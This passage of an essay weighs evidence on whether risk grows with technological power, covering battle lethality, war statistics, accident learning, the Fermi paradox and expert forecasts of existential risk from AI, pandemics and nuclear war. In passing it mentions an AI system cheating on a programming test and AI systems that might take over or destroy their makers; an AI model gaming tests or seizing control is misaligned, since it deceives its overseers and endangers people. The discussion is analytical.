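Yet battles became safer for the average soldier. Around 1630, a day of battle typically killed or injured 15 per cent of the winning army and 30 per cent of the losing one. In 33 engagements of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Israelis lost about 1.8 per cent of their troops a day and their opponents about 2.7 per cent.

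The main reason is that armies spread out. In antiquity, 100,000 soldiers stood on about one square kilometre. The same number covered about 20 square kilometres in Napoleon's time and 3,500 in 1973. The 1973 army's weapons were about 825 times as lethal in total as the ancient army's, but they were spread over so much more ground that lethality per square metre was less than a quarter of the ancient level. Lawrence adds in *Dispersion versus Lethality* that soldiers made better use of cover and fought at longer range.

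Armies did not always adapt to new weapons at once. In the mid-nineteenth century, a new pointed bullet extended the effective range of infantry rifles from under 200 metres to over 1,000, and casualty rates doubled for a time. But new weapons also spread slowly. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), in which Dupuy's Historical Evaluation and Research Organization first developed the index, found that armies usually took 15 to 20 years to adopt a weapon after its invention.

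The index is rough. The Dupuy Institute's *Theoretical Lethality Index (TLI)* acknowledges that the historical sources are incomplete and inconsistent, and that researchers had to fill the gaps with military judgement. *A note on Dupuy's QJM and new square law* (2003) also found mathematical discrepancies in Dupuy's model of combat. These problems are good reasons to distrust the model's predictions, but the evidence that casualties fell doesn't depend on the model. Helmbold's study for the US Army, *Trends in Land Combat* (1998), found that the share of an army lost in a battle fell by about a third per century over 400 years. Old records over-represent the biggest and bloodiest battles, but Helmbold thought that casualties really had declined. He may have used many of the same battles as Dupuy, so his study is only a partly independent check.

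An army's yearly casualty rate can rise even as its losses per day of battle fall. American divisions lost about 13 per cent of their soldiers per day of fighting in the Civil War and 4 per cent in the First World War. But Civil War battles were short and days or weeks apart, whereas fighting in 1918 could go on for months, so the yearly casualty rate of American ground troops rose from 24 to 53 per cent. The American rate fell to 18 per cent in the Second World War, but the Soviet rate was 88 per cent, higher than Russia's 63 per cent in the First.

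These figures also leave out civilians. *Personnel Attrition Rates in Historical Land Combat Operations* (Helmbold, 1996) found little trustworthy data on civilian casualties in any period. This gap is serious because city residents can't protect themselves from more powerful weapons by spreading out, as armies did. Paris has about 20,000 people per square kilometre, roughly four times the density of a Napoleonic army in the field.

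Dupuy's group treated the atomic bomb as an exception for a different reason. It was the only invention they found that had changed the balance of power by itself, without new tactics. In an annex to the 1964 report, the historian Theodore Ropp wrote that nobody really knew how much damage a modern industrial society could take. The countries that recovered from the world wars had a lot of help from undamaged places, and there might be none after a large nuclear war.

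### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run. He attributed much of the decline to stronger states, trade, wider sympathy and better reasoning. His evidence includes the "long peace" since 1945, in which the great powers have almost never fought one another directly. If he is right, humanity became much less violent as it became much more powerful.

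Pinker counts deaths as a share of the world's population, which makes old wars look worse. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that this can make war seem to decline even if wars kill as many people as ever. For existential risk, though, the share is the better measure, because extinction kills everyone, whatever the population's size.

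Death tolls from early wars are very uncertain, which makes them hard to compare with modern ones. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million, or about 3 to 15 per cent of the world's population at the time. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent, so the rebellion may have killed a similar share of people or one several times larger. Historians long relied on Chinese tax records, which may have shown a fall in population partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people.

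A bigger problem is that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) illustrates it with human height. If Americans still averaged 1.7 metres but their heights were distributed like the sizes of wars, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who walked along a line of these people would pass one tiny person after another and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

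Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths and the largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the chance that a war kills at least x people is roughly proportional to

x^(−0.53).

Wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare, so a quiet half-century may mean only that a very large war has not happened yet.

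He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. There was one every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many histories in which the causes of war never changed. About 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

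That figure is for a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. If we fix the dates in advance and assume that the 24 large wars came at a constant average rate, the chance of five or fewer between 1940 and 2003 is only about 15 per cent. Fixing the dates is partly justified, since nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from 1945. But people began to talk about a long peace only after they had noticed it, so the 15 per cent figure probably makes the peace look slightly more unusual than it was. Neither probability is low enough to be strong statistical evidence that war had changed.

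Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last 100 years beyond 2003 to count as a statistically significant change. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more information about who fought and why might need less time. Even with no more large wars at all, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has since led to a war far above his threshold for a large war.

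If nothing has changed since 1945, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century. But the test for a change needs another century of data, so it can't show that nothing has changed. Clauset says only that any change can't have been dramatic. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that found a change, mostly around 1950 or 1965.

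Cirillo and Taleb looked much further back, at 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. Taken at face value, their data suggest that the average war has an infinite death toll, which is impossible because no war can kill more than everyone. They therefore stretched the scale of deaths with the formula

z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L)),

where y is the death toll as a share of population, scaled up to today's world, L is the smallest toll they count, and H is the number of people alive, which they put at 7.2 billion. The formula hardly changes ordinary wars. A toll of 72 million becomes about 72.4 million. But a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would have a z of about 33 billion, and z has no upper limit. They could then use standard methods for extreme events and convert the answer back.

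The estimated true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because it accounts for wars that are possible but haven't happened. The number of large wars also shows no trend over the past 500 years. In his part of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo concludes that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller treated the start of a war and its growth as separate questions. He found that countries became less likely to start conflicts after the Cold War, but not over the two centuries he studied as a whole. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow once they began, which worried him more. Helmbold found that the trend also depends on the kind of war, with new wars between states starting at a constant rate and civil wars at a slowly rising one.

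Pinker's claim of a long decline in war is therefore plausible but unproven. The data are at least as hard to reconcile with the view that harm must grow with power. Clauset's wars run from the age of the musket to that of the hydrogen bomb, and one unchanging pattern fits their sizes quite well. This is consistent with the view that risk has no fixed relation to power. However, none of those wars was a nuclear exchange, so we can't use them to estimate how large one would be.

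### Learning from accidents

The record is much clearer for accidents. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett has calculated that an airline passenger's chance of dying on a given flight fell worldwide from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, while airlines carried far more people. Natural disasters killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and about a tenth as many in the 2010s, although the world's population was almost four times as large.

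Wealth explains part of this, since rich countries can afford strong buildings and good hospitals. But poor countries also learned to prevent deaths cheaply. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country later built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings, and in 2007 a storm at least as strong killed about 3,400.

Aviation became safer largely because people investigated crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, killing dozens of people, engineers recovered wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurized another Comet's cabin in a tank of water until it burst. They found that the metal had cracked from repeated strain, and manufacturers changed their designs, which made later flights safer.

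Learning from accidents can't protect humanity if the first accident kills everyone. Suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and that people learn enough from each accident to cut the risk by nine-tenths. Over the centuries they will have far fewer accidents than people who learn nothing. But the chance of at least one accident in the first hundred years is 63 per cent for both groups, because nobody can learn from the first accident until it has happened.

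People can still learn from smaller failures. Airlines collect reports of near misses, and a pathogen leak that infects nine laboratory workers can reveal the same broken procedure as one that infects millions. How much this helps depends on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones. An AI system that cheats on a programming test may reveal a fault that would matter later, but a system capable of taking over might fail in ways that no weaker system could.

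### Pinker's doubts about existential threats

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker accepts that the stakes of human extinction could not be higher, but he thinks people exaggerate the danger and that constant warnings of doom may lead to fatalism. He regards a probability such as one in a thousand as little more than a measure of somebody's confidence, since nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters. He also says that data on the largest wars and attacks are too scattered to give a reliable estimate, so all we know is that "very bad things can happen."

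That is a fair description of heavy-tailed data, but it also weakens his case. If the largest events are too rare for us to estimate the risk, we can't use them to show that it is small.

*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* examines the section almost line by line. It argues that the mere possibility of "very bad things" justifies modest spending to prevent them. Pinker claims that psychological biases inflate experts' estimates, but the pages he cites do not mention those biases, according to the critique. It also points out that other biases, such as overconfidence, can make people underestimate the danger.

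They also disagree about the Y2K bug, a fault in how old computer programs stored dates. Many people feared it would cause chaos on 1 January 2000, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker says that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble. But according to the critique, the news report he relied on called some of the fears legitimate and credited the repairs with helping financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

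Pinker's argument is the stronger one. Comparing people who prepared with people who didn't is a good way to find out whether a threat was exaggerated, although some of those who didn't prepare may have used software that others had already repaired. But we can learn very little about pathogens or nuclear weapons from one false alarm about computers.

He also notes that people have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years. The failure of those predictions is a good reason to distrust prophets, and perhaps anyone who is very confident about a date. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because nobody would survive to look back on a correct prediction of extinction.

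### What survivors can infer

This is a form of survivorship bias, since only survivors can examine the record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Suppose a certain kind of disaster had a probability P of happening in some past period, and that there would still be observers today with probability Q if it did. Among the possible histories that contain observers, the share that includes the disaster is

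PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, the disaster will appear in only about 9 per cent of the histories that leave survivors. Observers who took that share as the true risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If nobody can survive the disaster, the share is zero, however likely the disaster was.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that our inability to observe our own extinction is not a reason to distrust the historical record. An example from the philosopher John Leslie helps to explain why. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, and the marksmen probably meant to miss. In the same way, humanity was more likely to survive if the risk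 was low, so our survival is evidence that it was.

Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction over the past century was equally likely to have been 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If our survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability that the risk was 50 per cent falls from one half to about 34 per cent. If our survival isn't evidence at all, that probability stays at one half. Thomas's side, which treats survival as evidence, seems to have the better argument, because we were less likely to survive if the risk was high, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction. But even then, one century of survival is only weak evidence about the risk.

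The dispute matters most for disasters that would leave no observers. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so the bias in our record of 81 years without one should be fairly small. For natural risks, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the bias usually changed their upper bounds on the risk by less than a factor of two.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided survivorship bias by comparing when Earth formed with when other planets did. If cosmic disasters often sterilized planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. This method works only for dangers from space or physics, since we can't infer from a planet's age what its inhabitants might invent.

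Survivorship bias can also make intelligence look more dangerous than it is. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) compares *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens itself, with horseshoe crabs, which have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence. He concludes that the long-term survival value of intelligence is unproven. That is true, but the comparison is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group of species that he chose because they lasted. Most species without general intelligence have died out.

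### The silent sky

One intelligent species may be too few to judge by, but other planets might have more. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, many of them far older than the Sun, and a civilization that spread from star to star could cross it in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked in 1950 where everybody was.

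In the 1990s Robin Hanson argued that we see no alien civilizations because at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads through space is extremely unlikely. He called this the Great Filter. If the filter lies in our past, for example because life almost never begins, humanity has already been lucky. If it lies in our future, nearly every civilization that reaches our level of technology fails to go much further, perhaps because it destroys itself.

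Let N be the number of stars in the galaxy, p the chance that a star produces a civilization like ours, and f the chance that such a civilization goes on to become visible. An empty sky suggests that

N × p × f

is not much more than one. If p is one in a million, the galaxy has had about 100,000 civilizations like ours, so f must be around 1 in 100,000 or less. That would be terrible news. But if p is one in a trillion, we would expect an empty sky even if every civilization survived. Bostrom therefore argued in 2008 that finding life on Mars with a separate origin would be a bad sign, because it would show that life begins easily and make a filter in our future more likely.

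The physician John Sotos proposed a particular filter in 2019. In his model, biotechnology gives many individuals the power to end their civilization. If E individuals have that power and each uses it with probability P in a given year, the civilization will last on average no longer than about

1 / (E × P)

years. With a million such people and a yearly chance of one in 100 million each, that is 100 years. Even with optimistic assumptions, Sotos estimated that human civilization would probably last only decades to centuries. Half of all civilizations would die in each such period, so after 80 of them only one in 10²⁴ would be left. That would be enough to empty the sky.

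But the model depends on the assumption that the danger never ends for any civilization. Suppose a billion civilizations arose and one in a million found a lasting defence against engineered disease. A thousand would survive, and one alone could fill the galaxy. The filter can explain the silence only if it stops almost every civilization, including the most cautious and united. That is much harder to believe than the claim that biotechnology is dangerous.

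In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether the apparent absence of other civilizations needs explaining. They argue that people have been misled by multiplying single best guesses. For example, suppose that nine things must go right for a civilization to appear around a star, and that each has a one-in-ten chance. Among 100 billion stars there should be about 100 civilizations, and an empty galaxy would be almost impossible. If instead we don't know the nine chances, and each is equally likely to be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still 100 civilizations. But the probability of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent, because a few very small chances are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

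Estimates of the number of civilizations in our galaxy often greatly understate the uncertainty, especially about how life begins. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" accounts for this uncertainty and finds a probability of between 53 and 99.6 per cent that we are alone in the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. Given these probabilities, it is not very surprising that we see no sign of other civilizations, and we don't need to suppose that civilizations destroy themselves to explain it.

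Their argument greatly weakens the case for a filter in our future without ruling one out. The silence is still slight evidence against the idea that civilizations are common and usually survive. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that we should favour theories on which there are many observers in our position. If so, civilizations like ours are probably common, and the filter is probably ahead. Philosophers disagree about that principle, which also favours almost any theory on which the universe is full of people.

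If the Great Filter lies in the future, it need not be extinction, since civilizations might just stay near home. Misaligned AI is also not a very good candidate for the filter, because a machine that destroyed its makers might then spread through the galaxy, and astronomers have seen no sign of that.

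## What forecasters expect, and how far to trust them

We can't calculate the probability of extinction from the record of wars and accidents, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. For AI alone, the estimates range from almost zero to more than 50%. Some come from people whose past accuracy has been measured, and in a few studies, researchers asked directly how the risk would change if a technology became more capable.

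### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the best known. He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together.

He therefore gives nuclear weapons, thousands of which already exist, a hundredth of the risk he gives AI. Most of the danger on his list comes from technologies that people are still developing or haven't thought of yet. Someone who believed in Bostrom's urn would expect this, but these are also the technologies for which there is the least evidence that could lower an estimate.

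Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know even the order of magnitude. It also points out that he never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. He might mean only systems that seize power for themselves, or also AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner.

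In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new risk estimates because none had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Part of the fall in climate risk came from lower emissions than people had feared, and part came from better science, which had narrowed the likely warming from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. As he says, the narrower range showed that the worst cases had been less likely all along, not that the world had become safer.

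On AI, he was encouraged that the leading systems had become language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text and are not agents by nature. But he worried that the world's largest companies had begun to race one another. Companies now run language models as agents for many hours at a time, so the shift to language models is less reassuring than it was.

### The 2022 tournament

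Ord's estimates are one person's, but the Forecasting Research Institute also collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters between June and October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the process. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

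The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster said 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The gap was much wider for some technologies than for others:

| | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts in the field: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
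| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

AI ranks first in all three columns. But superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4 per cent against 2.1), so which technology is most dangerous depends on how severe a disaster one means. Many participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. That is a good reason to doubt that extinction is likely, but a much weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control to AI, which the tournament's questions did not cover.

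The experts' figure for pathogens is the least reliable in the table. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. Their forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both could be right if most of the danger comes from accidents or arises after 2050, but Williams suggests that some respondents may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen.

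Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that four months of discussion changed few minds on either side. They suspect that participants looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already thought. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The suspicion may be right, but people can also agree about the next few years and honestly disagree about what comes later.

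The format didn't help, since several participants complained of slow written exchanges with teammates who hardly took part. Of the experts, 51 per cent dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook on danger as well as knowledge of each technology.

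### How the early predictions turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. On this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave 24.6 per cent.

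They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 by a factor of 30 to 60. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a forecast that simply extended current trends.

The Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the superforecasters did not necessarily underestimate the danger from AI as well. Someone who expected faster progress in mathematics might still have thought extinction very unlikely.

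A survey after the tournament seems to offer better evidence. The superforecasters who took part had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, they raised it to 1 per cent. With the same assumption, about 20 AI experts went from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Both groups appear to have expected much more danger from more capable AI.

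However, the second question asked about extinction from any cause. In the main tournament, the median forecasts for that were already 1 per cent among superforecasters and 6 per cent among experts of all kinds, with no assumption about AI. The apparent rise may therefore come largely from asking a broader question.

### Newer surveys about AI

AI researchers disagree even more than the tournament's participants did. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

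*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares these answers with those of AI models. The models' estimates averaged 10.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent falling between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Estimates from newer models were closer together but no higher. This agreement is probably weak evidence, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including many discussions of Ord's one-in-ten estimate.

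### What technology adds to pandemic risk, and what it removes

The best way to test whether people expect danger to rise with capability is to ask them about both the old danger and the new one, as the tournament did for pandemics. Participants estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. Several teams calculated that if such pandemics continued at their historical rate, the chance of one by 2100 would be 20 to 24 per cent.

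The median superforecaster put the chance of a pandemic of this size from a natural pathogen at only 3.6 per cent, and the median biorisk expert put it at 8.1 per cent. These estimates were low mostly because of modern medicine and public health. For engineered pathogens, the medians were 4 and 10.3 per cent. Adding the medians gives rough totals of about 8 and 18 per cent, both below the historical rate. These forecasters expected technology to prevent at least as many pandemics of this size as it caused.

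For extinction, however, superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was about five times as likely a cause as a natural one, and the experts thought it was a hundred times as likely. So the same growth in knowledge may make large pandemics rarer but a pandemic that causes extinction more likely.

### If AI reaches a given level

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar estimates. If these annual rates held for ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would be about 3 per cent at the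 lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher.

The experts also thought safeguards could offset about nine-tenths of the increase. The Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4 per cent if three safeguards were in place: the leading models could not be downloaded, companies protected them against attempts to bypass their refusals, and the law made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. But anyone can download fairly capable models today, and American rules on DNA screening still have gaps, so the higher figure may better reflect current conditions.

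These forecasts support the view that risk has no fixed relation to power. The AI is equally capable in both versions of the influenza scenario, yet the median risk estimate differs threefold. But the forecasters were estimating the effect safeguards would have if they worked, which nobody has measured.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. If forecasters behaved as the study predicted, their estimates of the yearly risk should then have moved towards 1.5 per cent.

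They don't seem to have done so. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters for that summer's laboratory trial, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though it also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps these people were less worried to begin with, trusted the companies' safeguards, or found passing the test less alarming once a model had done it. Whatever the reason, a conditional forecast may not even predict what forecasters will think when the condition comes true, let alone the real risk.

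The estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Sixty-five answered again after learning that AI had given beginners no measurable help with the trial's core tasks. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent and the range narrowed, but 30 of them didn't change their estimates.

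Parry and colleagues then asked about imaginary future trials. If a quarter of beginners with AI succeeded, instead of about one in twenty, the median risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. Both answers roughly fit

r = 0.3 × (2/3 + m/3),

where r is the yearly risk in per cent and m is how many times as often beginners succeed. With m at 5, r is 0.7, and with m at 10 it is 1.2. In other words, the group answered as if a third of today's risk came from people whose chances would improve as much as the beginners' did, and the rest came from sources such as states, experts and accidents that AI would leave unchanged. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but it shows how a large gain in skill can produce a smaller rise in risk.

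Even the forecasters' baseline of 0.3 per cent looks low. If a laboratory accident or vaccine trial started the 1977 influenza pandemic, and it killed 700,000 people, then there has been one such event in the 81 years since 1945, a rate of about 1.2 per cent a year, though laboratories may be safer now. COVID-19 killed many times more than 100,000 people without coming close to causing extinction, so none of these figures helps much in estimating extinction risk.

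A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. If AI outperforms virologists early, it will probably write better software and help people find safer vaccines too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tells its experts to consider what else a model could do if it passed a given test. It concludes that nobody can calculate risk directly from capability, because the links between them are too complex.

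### Why the numbers are weak

Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and so get better at judging the chance of rain, but nobody can practise this way on extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who later helped to run the tournament, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term signs of long-term danger are hard to find.

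The Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk, which may be a sign of good judgement. But the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together.

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them, and 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the field draws on an unrepresentative group with an unusual vision of the future, in which failing to reach technological maturity counts as a catastrophe. If this is right, two people could expect the same events and still give different probabilities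 of existential catastrophe because they define it differently. Counting deaths, as the tournament did, avoids this problem but leaves out permanent tyranny.

Wording can matter far more than any of this. When the Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. Wording probably has less effect on experts who have thought about the subject for years, but it still has some. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the figure for the broader question, although a narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

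A bet may not settle a disagreement about risk any better than a survey does. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet Steven Pinker that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. UnHerd gives the stake as $400. Rees would win if COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, but the bet does not appear to have been settled, because the virus's origin is still in dispute. Whether to name a winner was already an open question when the *New Statesman* published *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to lose and thought that would be the wrong result.

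So even a precise prediction about a disaster that everyone noticed can be impossible to score. A clear win for Pinker would not have proved much either, because even if such events happened once a century on average, the chance of one in the four years from 2017 to 2020 would have been only about 4 per cent.

### Why people disagree about AI

Better facts might not bring the two sides much closer. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down arguments from hundreds of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI, looked for claims that couldn't both be true, and separated the basic disagreements from those that followed from them.

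About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were over causes, such as whether good AI systems could restrain bad ones, 26 per cent were over forecasts, and 11 per cent were over values. Only 19 per cent were over present facts, although facts made up 39 per cent of what people said. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and roughly agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have before. Yampolskiy thinks past countermeasures are a poor guide because there may be no second chance.

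Podcast guests are not typical experts, and AI models had to fill in many premises that speakers left unstated. But the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. They spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, since the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

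Most people on both sides of this debate accept that AI is becoming more powerful. They disagree about whether testing, competition between companies, and governments will make that power safer or more dangerous. An average of their probabilities hides this disagreement, since a group's median can be 5 per cent even when hardly anyone in it thinks the probability is 5 per cent.

### Whether forecasters expect the danger to pass

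Most surveys ask for a probability by a single date, which isn't enough to show whether the hazard rate is rising or falling. The tournament asked about several dates. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001 per cent by 2030, 0.03 per cent by 2050 and 0.38 per cent by 2100. The implied hazard rate is nearly five times as high between 2050 and 2100 as between 2030 and 2050.

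In the survey after the tournament, forecasters estimated the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The AI experts gave 6 per cent by 2100 and 7 per cent by 2200. On those estimates most of the risk falls before 2100, as one would expect of a transition risk. The superforecasters gave 1 per cent and 3 per cent, which implies that the risk does not decline after 2100.

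That is the closest any of these forecasts comes to testing the time of perils hypothesis, but it is a poor test. Only 23 experts answered. When the question instead assumed AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year, their medians were 3 per cent by 2100 and 5 per cent by 2200, a much smaller drop in the hazard rate. The survey also stopped at 2200, and whether cumulative risk stays finite depends on later centuries.
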